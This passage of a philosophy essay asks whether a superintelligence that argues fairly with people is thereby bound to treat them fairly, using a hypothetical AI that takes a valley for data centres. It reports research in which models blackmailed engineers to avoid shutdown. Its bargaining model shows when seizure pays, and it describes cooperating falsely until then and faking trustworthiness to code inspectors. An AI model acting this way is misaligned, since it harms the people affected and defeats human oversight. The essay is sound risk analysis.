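Hoppe claims more than Habermas, since he thinks that arguing directly commits people to property rights. Murphy and Callahan (2006), in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic*, largely share his political conclusions but think that his argument could establish only limited and temporary rights. People need their brains to argue, but they don't need both kidneys, so someone can argue without contradiction that the state may take a healthy person's spare kidney to save a patient. Similarly, someone can respect his opponent's control over his own body throughout a debate while arguing that the army should conscript that opponent if there is an invasion.

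Hoppe answered the point about time by saying that his proof of property rights, like a mathematical proof, holds whether or not anyone is arguing. Murphy and Callahan agree that a proof stays valid, but it can establish only what follows from its premises. Even if it is always true that people need control over their bodies while they argue, it does not follow that they have a right to that control when they have stopped.

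A defender of Hoppe might say that using force is unjustifiable because the victims are in no position to argue about it. A conscript under fire, for example, can hardly debate the justice of the draft. Murphy and Callahan answer with a story about a man who shouts at the screen in a cinema that requires silence. As the staff drag him out, he demands that they justify themselves, and they tell him to be quiet. He concludes that nobody can justify the rule, because it forbids discussion. He is wrong because people can discuss the rule before the film. The system in the valley could likewise point out that it spent three weeks discussing the clearance before starting it. The man agreed to the rule when he bought his ticket, whereas the residents agreed to nothing. This difference in consent is very important, but one can see why without knowing anything about the presuppositions of argument.

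Murphy and Callahan also think that the rights Hoppe argues for would cover only the people in the debate. Aristotle held that barbarians were natural slaves. If he debated this only with other Greeks, he could grant his opponents every right that arguing requires and deny the same rights to barbarians. His view wouldn't be unjustifiable just because he could never have justified it to a barbarian. Nobody justifies zoos to polar bears, and most people don't conclude that zoos are unjustifiable. To refute Aristotle, we would have to show that barbarians deserve the same rights as Greeks, and Hoppe's argument does not help with that. The system could similarly debate the valley only with the regional government.

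Van Dun, in *Comment on R.P.Murphy's & Gene Callahan's Critique of Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethics*, complains that Murphy and Callahan do very little to place Hoppe's case in the context of argumentation, which is crucial to it. The complaint has some merit. Hoppe meant to show that nobody can justify other property rules without contradiction, and he knew that people live under other rules. But the more closely his argument is tied to the context of justification, the less it helps the residents, because a system that has stopped trying to justify itself has left that context.

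Another of Murphy and Callahan's examples comes closer to what seems wrong in the valley. A judge hears a convicted prisoner's appeal. She lets him speak freely and considers everything he says, but she does not think he has any right to walk out. She can give him a fair hearing and deny him his freedom without contradiction. If the appeal succeeds, however, she has to let him go. The system heard the residents' argument, found it sound and still did what they had argued against. But the judge's duty to release the prisoner comes from her office, and the system holds no office that would give it a similar duty.

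### Three ways to speak and take the valley

Whether the system contradicts itself depends on what it claims about its own conduct. It might tell the residents that nobody may take people's homes without their consent, and then take theirs. Taking the homes would not contradict what it said in the way another statement could. A doctor who tells her patients not to smoke and then lights a cigarette has not said that smoking is harmless, and she may agree that she shouldn't do it. The system could likewise say, "I am doing something I am not allowed to do", and that might be true.

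If the system agrees that nobody may take homes without consent, it contradicts itself by also claiming that it is entitled to the valley. It could try to remove the contradiction by claiming to be an exception, but then it would have to give a reason, which the residents could examine like any other. If it never believed the norm, it was lying and broke the rule of sincerity during the debate.

A more careful system might assert only facts. It would tell the residents how high the water will rise, how many houses stand in the way, and how much computing capacity it expects to gain. When the retired engineer corrected its figures, it would thank her and change them. It could do all this sincerely and follow every norm that applies to claiming something is true. If somebody asked whether it had a right to the valley, it could decline to answer, because the rules only require speakers to give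 reasons for what they assert, and it has asserted nothing about rights. It could then take the valley without contradicting itself, since none of its figures imply that it must let the residents stay.

A system could also say openly that it claims no right. According to Thucydides, Athenian envoys did this in 416 BC when they told the people of the small island of Melos to submit. They said they would not make fine speeches about their right to rule, because questions of justice arise only between parties of equal power. The Melians argued well and refused. The Athenians besieged the island, killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

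A system that says "I claim no right to your valley, and I will take it on Thursday" is just as brutal, but it does not contradict itself. Apel's speaker contradicts himself, if at all, by asserting as true that he has no obligation to recognise other people as equals. This system asserts only that it will take the valley on Thursday, and it can listen to arguments that it won't.

People find it difficult to stop justifying what they do, because they usually want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The Athenians went on to tell the Melians that anyone with their power would do the same, which is close to an excuse. A system that learned to speak from human writing might also have this habit of justifying itself. But a superintelligence could lack it, and then it would make no claim to which Apel's argument could apply.

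These systems contradict themselves only when they claim an entitlement that their own norms rule out. The argument from debate therefore doesn't work against a system that openly takes the valley without claiming a right to it. The residents might still prefer a system that contradicts itself, because they could at least try to shame it. The system that lost to the schoolteacher no longer claims that it is entitled to the valley, so its words are consistent. If it believes that it is doing wrong, its conduct conflicts with its belief, and whether it would care about that is a question for premise 5.

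### Whether what models say carries over to what they do

Even if a system could argue fairly with people and treat them unfairly without contradicting itself, the way it talks might still help people predict how it will act. Some evidence about this comes from research that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in 2025. Models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Presumably most of these models would have advised against blackmail if a user had asked.

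*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of training older Claude models to behave better. One was to train a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. In this training someone else always had to decide what to do, whereas in the test the model itself had to act. Even so, its rate of misbehaviour in one set of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero.

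Training a model directly on situations like those in the test also improved its score, but not its results in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that giving advice worked better because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They also reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three by training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

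So a model that learned to give other people good advice also did better when it had to act itself. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a system which argues fairly will treat people fairly. But the improvement came from training, and the results give no reason to think that the model changed its conduct because it noticed a conflict with its advice. Developers could probably also train a model to give excellent advice and behave terribly without contradicting itself in anything it says.

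Good behaviour also doesn't always carry over from one setting to another, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations suggests. A system that had learned to be fair in public debates might have learned nothing about how to treat people afterwards. The residents would learn more by watching what it did after losing an argument about something it wanted, preferably with much less at stake than a valley.

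## Checking whether a committed system would act on its commitment

Suppose the first four premises are true, so that by debating with the residents, the system has committed itself to respecting them when it builds. The system has no answer to the schoolteacher's objection. To conclude that it will keep the waiting excavators out of the village, we still need premise 5, that a rational system acts on its commitments.

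The orthogonality thesis is relevant here because people who worry about AI risk can agree that the system would contradict itself by taking the valley and still expect it to take the valley.

### Three ways out of a contradiction

A man tells his neighbours that nobody should water a garden during the drought, but waters his own at night. When one of them catches him, he can withdraw what he said, stop discussing the drought, or stop watering. He can't work out from logic alone which to do, and only the last saves water.

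The system could likewise withdraw its claim that it may take the valley, stop arguing, or change its plans. Only changing its plans would protect the residents. But a system that wants computing capacity would give up far more of what it wants by changing its plans than by doing either of the others, so it would try those first even if it disliked contradicting itself.

If premises 3 and 4 are both true, the system could be consistent only by leaving the valley alone. Withdrawing one sentence would not be enough, because the system accepted the residents' equal standing by arguing with them, and under premise 4 that standing covers what it does with their land. It could not stop arguing either, because under premise 3 it cannot do without earnest argument. If either premise is false, as seems likely for many superintelligences, one of these easier remedies is available.

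The system could also stay inconsistent. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes making AI safe with a moral proof but concedes that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild" and that agents live with it all the time, as when people think "I know I shouldn't, but" and eat the cheesecake. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that someone willing to be called irrational can "skip away happily" with his old belief.

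Some inconsistencies would get in the way of the system's goals, even if it didn't care about being consistent. If it believed both that the rock would bear the dam and that it wouldn't, it could not plan the dam. But it could accept that the residents' refusals count, build as if they didn't, and still get every calculation right. A system that is good at achieving its goals therefore has a practical reason to resolve the inconsistency about the rock, but not the one about the residents.

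A committed superintelligence would change its plans if it already had the further final goal of respecting the residents or keeping its commitments. Its commitment would threaten the orthogonality thesis only if recognising such a commitment were enough to change the plans of any sufficiently intelligent system, whatever that system wanted before.

### Whether an argument can move every possible mind

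Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for any argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not accept it. He first points out that there are about two to the power of a trillion possible minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

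Counting possible minds proves little by itself, since no mind can square the circle with ruler and compass, however many minds there are. Yudkowsky's other argument is much better. A mind is a physical system, so something physical happens in it when it accepts an argument. Suppose a transistor puts out +3 volts at that moment. Somebody could build almost the same mind with a trapdoor under the transistor and a "little gray man" who climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts. This mind would hear the same argument and not assent. Anyone who thinks the argument would convince every mind has to explain what would stop the little man from changing the output.

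Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook this because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program and can overrule it. But the program is the AI, and nobody else is inside to read it. Removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock, not a perfectly impartial philosopher. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. In the valley, an engineer could put the little man between the excavators' controls and the system's conclusion that it must respect the residents.

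A reply, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, accepts all this and points out that it applies just as much to logic. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "If A then B". In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows from the others. The tortoise accepts that too but still rejects the conclusion, and Achilles can go on adding premises forever. There could also be minds that expect whatever has happened most often to happen least in future. They would keep using this method even though it always fails, because by their own rule its past failures are a reason to expect it to work next time. The possibility of such minds doesn't make logic invalid or the age of the earth a matter of opinion.

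The system's commitment could therefore be real even though some minds would ignore it. This helps defend the first four premises, but it isn't enough to support premise 5. A commenter on the essay distinguished an argument that would convince even a rock from one that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The arguments for quantum mechanics are probably compelling in the second sense, since a mind that rejected them would make worse predictions, and a mind that rejected modus ponens could hardly design a dam. But it is hard to see what a mind would do worse by ignoring the residents' standing, unless the residents could help or hinder it.

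According to Armstrong, anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must maintain that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have. It follows that a being with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to design such an algorithm, as would a human society with a million years and every incentive. No training rewards or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Even a rich and highly motivated human society could not pursue the goal itself, a claim Armstrong thinks runs against everything we know about human nature. That last claim is plainly false for the goal in the valley, since Liverpool flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn for water in 1965, although the villagers had marched through the city to object.

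A defender of premise 5 might reply that he only calls such agents irrational and doesn't deny that they exist. That position is coherent, but it doesn't refute the thesis. Finding a contradiction in the goal itself wouldn't refute it either. Armstrong notes that an agent could have the goal of disproving modus ponens within classical logic, and could pursue it even though it would never succeed.

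### Whether a general intelligence would revise its goals

The little gray man shows that someone could build a mind that ignores its moral conclusions. It is less clear whether such a mind could be a superintelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. They doubt that a machine with only this ability could threaten humanity.

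A chess program that searches for good moves is not dangerous, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. But looking beyond the task can also lead to better behaviour. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy the game, or may stop playing to attend to something more important.

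Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They don't suppose it could realise that some things matter more than Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

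The system in the valley has worked out that the residents vote and that they could cut its cables. It understands their grief well enough to predict what each of them will say about leaving. It would be odd if a system that understands this much could never ask whether the data centres were worth the grief. People sometimes question their own goals, change their minds, and live differently afterwards. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence wouldn't do this has to say at which step it would stop. Müller and Cannon list four possibilities: it cannot reflect on its goals, it can but does not, it reflects but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the new ones.

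Häggström chooses the third, with exceptions. He thinks a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because it can do whatever humans can. He also thinks it would act on its goals, because that is what having a goal means for a machine. He leaves open how often it would reflect but, like Bostrom, expects it to judge any new goal by its present one. A paperclip-maker that considered caring about ecosystems instead would nearly always find that keeping its current goal led to more paperclips.

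His main exception is a bargain in which a stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip-maker agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a pile of a hundred quadrillion paperclips. The paperclip-maker would then give up its goal of making paperclips because doing so would lead to more of them.

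Häggström also answers the complaint about the arbitrary line. A superintelligence can consider any thought that we can, but it will not accept all of them, just as a clever person is less likely than a foolish one to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. The claim that keeping promises is better is false if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", and the machine is right to reject it. If "better" means something else, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept the claim but see no reason to act on it.

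Häggström's first reading of "better" is implausible, since a system that knew English would know that the residents don't mean that. But his second reading still raises a problem for premise 5. The system can understand exactly what the schoolteacher means by "wrong" and agree with her, yet see no connection between that and computing capacity.

He admits a weakness in his account of how goals stay fixed. It assumes that machines can have stable final goals and judge everything by them, which is part of the theory he is defending. If recognising a moral truth could change a final goal directly, the system would not need to consult its old goal first. Some people seem to change this way, for instance after visiting a slaughterhouse, but it is hard to know whether such a visitor has acquired a new final goal or has learned what her old concern about suffering required.

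### How a system might reason its way to ethics

A system may not know exactly what its final goal is. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether staples count as paperclips, and whether clips count if they are too flimsy to hold anything or if nobody could ever use them because all the people and paper have become paperclips. Similar questions arise in the valley, such as whether a chip adds to computing capacity if it is never switched on or melts after a second, and whether the retired engineer's brain counts.

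Programmers could not answer all such questions beforehand, so Petersen thinks the system would have to learn its final goal, and he proposes that it do so by seeking coherence. It would look for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs, plans and other aims, and any of these could be revised. He turns to coherence because learning a final goal otherwise seems impossible. If the system corrected its goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along, and if it had no standard, the change would be arbitrary and it would have learned nothing.

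Petersen then tries to show that this search would bring in other people. Software can copy itself and split, so no sharp line separates the system's future self from a descendant that inherits its goal. The system relies on these successors to carry out what it intends. It should therefore see that it is a successor too, of its designers, and try to carry out what they intended. They presumably wanted computing capacity that would be useful to someone. No sharp line separates their goals from other people's either, so the system would end up looking for a goal that makes the best sense of everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

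Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be this ethical at about 30 per cent. The early steps of his argument are plausible, and a system unsure of what "computing capacity" meant would have an excellent reason to learn what its designers wanted. The step from the designers' wishes to everyone else's is much weaker. A builder who doesn't know what his client means by a large kitchen asks the client, not the tenants of the house he is about to knock down, because he would learn nothing about the kitchen from their wishes. Petersen also grants that his argument does not cover goals simple enough to need no learning. A designer might manage to specify one, such as the highest possible reading on a particular meter.

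He doesn't rely on the bolder idea, which he associates with the philosophers Immanuel Kant and Christine Korsgaard, that an agent becomes ethical just by seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world. As he notes, the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible and plans accordingly. Apel could reply that this Caligula contradicts himself as soon as he argues in earnest with his victims, but Caligula could remove the contradiction by silencing them.

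David Hume held that a being could have any values at all, however intelligent and rational it was, while Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) considers what would follow if Kant were right. If greater intelligence also brings greater rationality, machines that designed ever more intelligent machines would also produce ever more moral ones, which Chalmers calls a "morality explosion".

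Chalmers leans towards Hume, though he says he can't be certain. He also warns that Kant may have built morality into his idea of rationality, in which case a machine could become more intelligent without becoming more rational in Kant's sense. The Kantian possibility also carries a risk for designers, because a system that can reject its values as irrational might reject good ones too. If its makers had taught it never to touch an inhabited valley, it could reason its way out of that rule.

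In a footnote, Chalmers adds that most discussions of AI assume a design that keeps goals separate from reasoning. He thinks such designs are possible, at least in limited systems, but it isn't obvious that all AIs will have one or that it is a good route to AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and calls paperclip-maker scenarios highly unrealistic. It traces the separation to classical decision theory, which represents what an agent knows and what it prefers by independent variables. This warning is useful because people could easily mistake a mathematical convenience for a fact about machines. But the orthogonality thesis requires only that some superintelligence could keep its goals separate from its reasoning.

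### Gewirth's proof as a safety mechanism

Kornai wants a guarantee that covers every AI capable of following an argument, whichever designs people choose, and he hopes Alan Gewirth's reasoning can provide it. In brief, an agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. She needs freedom and well-being to act at all, so she must regard them as necessary goods and claim a right to them. Every other agent has the same grounds for the same claim, so by Gewirth's principle she must respect their rights as well as her own.

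Kornai compares this with geometry. We know that an AI will never square the circle with ruler and compass, however clever it is, without knowing anything about its goals. He wants moral guarantees of the same kind because the stakes are high. He estimates that safety from extinction requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while the best physical measurements are accurate to about twelve digits. He thinks only mathematics could provide the reliability required. Kornai says that if Gewirth's argument is free of errors, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for every AI that can understand the argument.

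Part of this programme has succeeded. *Safety without alignment* (2023) reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have formalised Gewirth's argument in a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. According to *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), the software revealed some minor problems in the argument and helped to fix them. Gewirth's conclusion therefore follows from his premises, as formalised, so critics have to reject one of the premises. One they could reject is that an agent who needs something must claim a right to it. The system in the valley needs electricity and will work hard to get it, but it needn't suppose that anyone owes it electricity.

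Even if its premises are true, the proof would not constrain the system the way geometry does. An AI cannot square the circle, whatever it thinks of the proof that this is impossible, but it may well succeed in taking the valley, because Gewirth's conclusion concerns what an agent must accept and not what it is able to do. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) describes an agent "designed to follow" Gewirth's principle as committed, on pain of contradiction, to acting in accord with everybody's rights, but that agent's motive comes from its designers.

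Kornai acknowledges that a powerful AI might refuse to be rational, and he suggests that still more powerful ones would restrain it. To support this, he would like a second theorem showing that no system of reasoning could surpass the others unless it also proved Gewirth's principle. AIs that respected the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage. Such a theorem could seriously weaken the orthogonality thesis, because it would connect respect with ability. However, Kornai calls these remarks speculative and offers no proof, and an AI could prove the principle without following it. He also worries that a superintelligence might not recognise humans as agents, much as an angler doesn't see an earthworm as one.

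He says that without the second theorem, the project amounts to studying how to design AIs that will voluntarily submit to ethical reasoning. Such AIs would be well worth having, and the residents would owe that benefit to the designers.

### Understanding what is right without wanting to do it

Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence might not care about acting ethically, but it could still be very good at ethics. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, allows that it might answer the question of what it ought to do better than anyone, and write excellent papers on the subject.

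Müller and Cannon doubt that this answer can save the case for AI risk. They ask whether a system could have moral insight without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But the system in the valley is motivated, because it wants computing capacity. It lacks only a motive to do what it knows to be right.

Humans do change their goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that we don't reason ourselves out of wanting to breathe or eat, and that a machine's final goal might be more like those drives than like a career. Whether it is depends on how people build the machine.

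According to Häggström, moral insight would stop a superintelligence whatever its goal only if three things were true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out. The argument from debate seems to require less, because a system that commits itself by arguing doesn't need to discover moral facts. But it still relies on premise 5, which is very close to the third condition, the hardest of the three to meet.

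On the other hand, the argument would do more for the residents if it worked, because Apel's norm is about their standing from the start, while an objectively true morality might not favour them. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence acting on that morality would have strong moral reasons to turn human brains into something that yields more pleasure per kilogram.

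Many philosophers accept some version of the claim that premise 5 depends on. Moral internalism, in the relevant form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motive to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite view.

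Dung argues that internalism would not protect anyone even if it were true. A professor might write superb papers on moral philosophy and never feel any pull to do what they recommend. Internalists usually admit that such a person could exist, but say that he does not sincerely judge that he ought to do these things, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. Likewise, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement.

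An internalist could defend premise 5 in the same way, by saying that if a system takes the valley, it never argued in earnest about whether it was allowed to. But this shifts the doubt to premise 2, because the residents could not know whether the system had been earnest until they saw what it did with the excavators.

Dung also says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a possible link of this kind. He thinks the capacity to respond to evidence and the capacity to respond to what matters morally may develop together. If they do, removing a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its intelligence would be difficult. He points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, among other things.

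Experience with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect rewards that its designers specify, suggests the opposite. Designers can train a system to excel at collecting almost any reward. Programs that play video games have learned to go round in circles forever because they score points that way. But a video game is much narrower than the world, and Dung leaves open whether designers could use just any reward to train all of a superintelligence's abilities. That open question may be the best hope for someone who wants to connect intelligence with respect. If broad competence always came with some concern for other people, the residents would be safer than the thesis suggests, unless somebody found a way to remove the concern afterwards.

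### Two meanings of "rational"

If "rational" means effective at reaching one's goals, premise 5 is false of the system in the valley. The system wants computing capacity, and the valley would provide a great deal of it. Leaving the houses standing and getting nothing in return would be a mistake by the system's own standards.

If being rational includes being consistent with one's commitments, premise 5 is true almost by definition. A system that commits itself to respecting the residents and then demolishes their homes is irrational in this sense. But then we need a reason to think a superintelligence would be rational in this sense, and its skill at planning isn't one. The argument seems convincing only if "rational" switches between meaning good at planning and meaning consistent with one's commitments.

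An agent cannot be very effective if it generally ignores its own conclusions, and a defender could try to use this fact to connect the two meanings. For example, a system that concludes it must drill before it builds and then never drills will complete few dams. But the conclusion about drilling is about how to get something the system wants. The system could always act on conclusions of that kind and never on conclusions about what it owes to others, just as the student who lost the argument about eating meat could still plan a steak dinner.

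The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom and Armstrong state it, is about skill in reaching goals. The reply that a truly rational being would also keep its commitments uses the second meaning, so it changes the subject rather than refuting the thesis. Critics may feel that this makes the thesis too easy to defend, but skill in reaching goals is what endangers the residents, whatever we call it.

Designers could still use the second meaning as a description of what to build. They might give a system the final goal of acting consistently with whatever it commits itself to, which would make Premise 5 true of that system. They would have to word the goal carefully, though, because a system that also wanted computing capacity would look for ways to get it without being inconsistent. It might avoid arguing with anyone who lived on land it could use, or edit its memory after a debate so that it no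 longer accepted what it had accepted there. To protect the valley, the system would have to want to keep its commitment to the residents even when it could drop the commitment without contradicting itself.

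## Working out what dependence on human cooperation changes

A system that can clear a valley overnight with its own excavators does not need anyone's cooperation. But if it relied on people to repair the excavators and build power lines for its data centres, the residents would have something to bargain with. Even a system that cared only about computing capacity would then have a reason to treat them well, and that reason would not come from what arguing presupposes. How far it protects them depends on what the system needs, who can supply it and how long the need lasts.

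### Labour, permission and criticism

The system might need labour and materials, say 600 electricians and the copper from a mine it doesn't own. To get them, it has to tell people what it wants and offer them something in return. But it can hire an electrician without arguing with her, by offering a wage that she accepts or declines. If she has doubts about the job, strategic speech may remove them as effectively as honest answers would. The system might not even need her agreement, since people have used forced labour to dig canals and lay railways.

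The system might instead need permission. Suppose the grid company refuses to connect any site that the residents have not approved in a vote. While this rule lasts, it protects the residents very well. A majority can stop the building without giving a good reason, and a shepherd who cannot put his reasons into words has the same vote as the schoolteacher. However, the system needs only what the grid company will accept as permission. If the company just counts the votes, the system can win the vote by misleading people.

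Of the three needs, only the need for honest information and criticism calls for earnest argument. To benefit from the retired engineer's calculations, the system has to judge whether they are correct, so it has to argue in earnest, at least about the dam.

This need also gives the system a reason to be trustworthy. A farmer who knows that the hillside slips after heavy rain may keep quiet about it if he expects to lose his house to the dam. To get honest answers from people like him, the system has to convince them that honesty won't hurt them, and over many years the easiest way to do that may be to make sure it doesn't. This is probably the best support that dependence can give the argument from debate. But it gives the system a reason to be trustworthy only toward people whose criticism is useful, and only on the subjects where it is useful.

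Any of these needs would weaken the objection that a superintelligence can ignore people, but none answers the objection that fair debate does not commit anyone to fair treatment afterwards. Unless these needs were permanent, the system could pay the electrician promptly, win the vote honestly and thank the engineer for her corrections, and still clear their street once the last cable was in place.

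### Why Apel denies that a bargain is ethics

Suppose the system sincerely offers the residents a contract under which they will work on the data centres for ten years and it will leave their houses alone for good. They accept, and both sides gain. This raises the question of what more the residents could want.

Apel considers agreements of this kind in his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, where he answers the German philosopher Hermann Lübbe. Lübbe thought that where no law settles the matter, justifying norms means negotiating them effectively, as when countries agree on how many whales each may catch. Apel concedes that successful politics often works this way, but he gives three reasons for denying that this is ethics.

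Apel's most basic point, which he makes against Hobbes, is that a self-interested party can sign an agreement while privately planning to break it whenever it can escape punishment. He calls such a party a "wolf" and its private plan a "criminal reservation". The system may sign because it needs electricians, while intending to clear the houses when robots can do the wiring. For nine years it will behave just like a partner that means to keep its word.

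Apel's next ground is that bargainers reach agreement through offers and threats. If the system threatens to build upstream and divert the river unless the residents accept a miserable wage, they may accept it even though nobody has given them any reason to think it is fair. The resulting compromise reflects what each side can do to the other. Apel thinks an ethical agreement has to rest on arguments that cover the interests of everyone it affects.

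His remaining ground is the effect on outsiders, as in his mafia example. A party reasoning strategically would even favor an agreement at a third party's expense if that were the easiest way to agree. The system and the residents might agree to send the hot waste water to a village downstream, and the residents would then benefit at the village's expense.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to deal with the wolf by appealing only to self-interest. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps fair agreements even when breaking them would be more advantageous. People can partly see what others are like. If those who keep agreements can recognise one another and avoid everyone else, the wolves will miss the best bargains.

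This argument might apply better to machines than to people, because a system could let inspectors read its code. If the system really acquired the disposition Gauthier describes, it would leave the residents' houses standing after it had stopped needing electricians. But it gets the good bargains by appearing to have the disposition. People are rather bad at hiding their characters, so for them the surest way to appear trustworthy may be to be trustworthy. A superintelligence that understands its inspectors better than they understand its code could fake the disposition more easily than acquire it.

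### When taking the valley pays better

A small model makes the wolf's calculation explicit. Suppose that cooperating with the residents is worth 60 units of computing capacity to the system, after it has paid them. If it tries to seize the valley and fails, it gets 0. If it succeeds, it gets *S*. When its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* × *S* on average, so it attempts the seizure when

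*p* × *S* > 60.

While human labour is irreplaceable, a seized valley is worth little, because the electricians have gone and nobody can keep the machines running. Suppose its value, *S*, is 50. Even a seizure certain to succeed would then be worth less than cooperation, so the system never tries. If robots later take over most of the repairs and *S* rises to 100, the system seizes the valley if its chance of success is above 0.6. If it eventually needs no people and can fill the whole valley with chips, *S* might be 240, and any chance above 0.25 is enough.

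This can happen without the system becoming stronger or changing its goal. If its chance of success stays at 0.5, it keeps the peace when *S* is 50 or 100 and attacks when *S* is 240. The residents' homes enter the calculation only as something that stands on the land.

Whether the system attacks also depends on any punishment people might impose for a failed attempt, such as confiscating machines, and on how likely it thinks they are to keep their side of the bargain. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will switch it off before it collects anything, cooperation is worth only 30 to it. The table gives the chance of success above which it attacks.

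| Assumptions | *S* = 50 | *S* = 100 | *S* = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation worth 60, failure costs nothing | never attacks | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Cooperation worth 60, failure costs 60 | never attacks | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Cooperation worth 30, failure costs nothing | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.125 |

Punishment makes an attack less tempting, but even with punishment the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.4 as the prize grows from 100 to 240. Distrust is more dangerous because it can lead the system to attack even people it cannot replace.

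The model treats the decision as a single choice, while real partners deal with each other repeatedly. A contract that comes up for renewal every year is worth more than one year's profit, which favours peace. But land that the system has seized also keeps producing, and a system that can delay the decision can cooperate until its chances improve, so it might have an excellent record for twenty years because it was waiting.

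Reputation is also missing. Other AIs might refuse to trade with a system that had robbed its partners, which could protect the residents if those AIs cared how it treated humans or feared that it would treat them the same way. But they might conclude that it robs only the weak, and keep trading with it. Slave traders in eighteenth-century Liverpool, for example, needed good credit with other merchants, and many had it.

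Finally, the system would not know *p* or *S* exactly. This could make it cautious, since a failed seizure may be impossible to undo. But if it is least sure whether people are about to switch it off, the uncertainty could lead it to strike early.

### People with nothing to offer

Hume thinks justice depends on a rough balance of power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines a species living among us that is rational but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks we would be bound by "the laws of humanity" to treat these creatures gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we chose to take.

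The residents would be in the same position as Hume's creatures if the system no longer needed anything from them and they could not harm it. They would still be able to reason, but Hume doesn't think this would entitle them to justice. Apel's principle implies the opposite, because it covers every being that can use language, however weak. If Apel's argument worked, it would protect people even when they had nothing to bargain with.

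Hume does still give his creatures the protection of humanity, by which he means kindness. The valley's residents could not rely on kindness, since the system in the example wants only computing capacity. Kindness has not always been reliable among humans either. Hume remarks that Europeans, being so much more powerful than the native peoples of America, were tempted to think of them as such creatures, and abandoned both justice and humanity towards them.

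Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion from his theory of agreement, in which rational agents accept moral constraints because each gains from the others' accepting them. Agents have no such gain from accepting constraints towards those who cannot contribute, and he says openly that animals, the unborn and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality of this kind. Many readers conclude that he has left out a large part of morality. They are probably right, but a system that accepts constraints only for mutual gain would have no reason to act on their objection.

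He does offer an argument against getting one's way by force, in a story about masters and slaves. The masters are tired of paying for whips and chains, so they offer to give them up if the slaves promise to go on serving. The slaves agree. Once the chains are gone, the former slaves see that only the threat had made the bargain attractive, and they stop serving. A system that frightened the residents into giving up their valley would likewise have to keep frightening them. That is a serious expense for human masters, but it might not be for a superintelligence with cameras on every lamp post.

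### Whether people would still be worth paying

The residents may have more to offer than they think. People often answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants could do a great deal for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks in places too narrow for our hands, or looking for smoke inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about three dollars' worth of sugar a day, and that for five dollars a day it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean.

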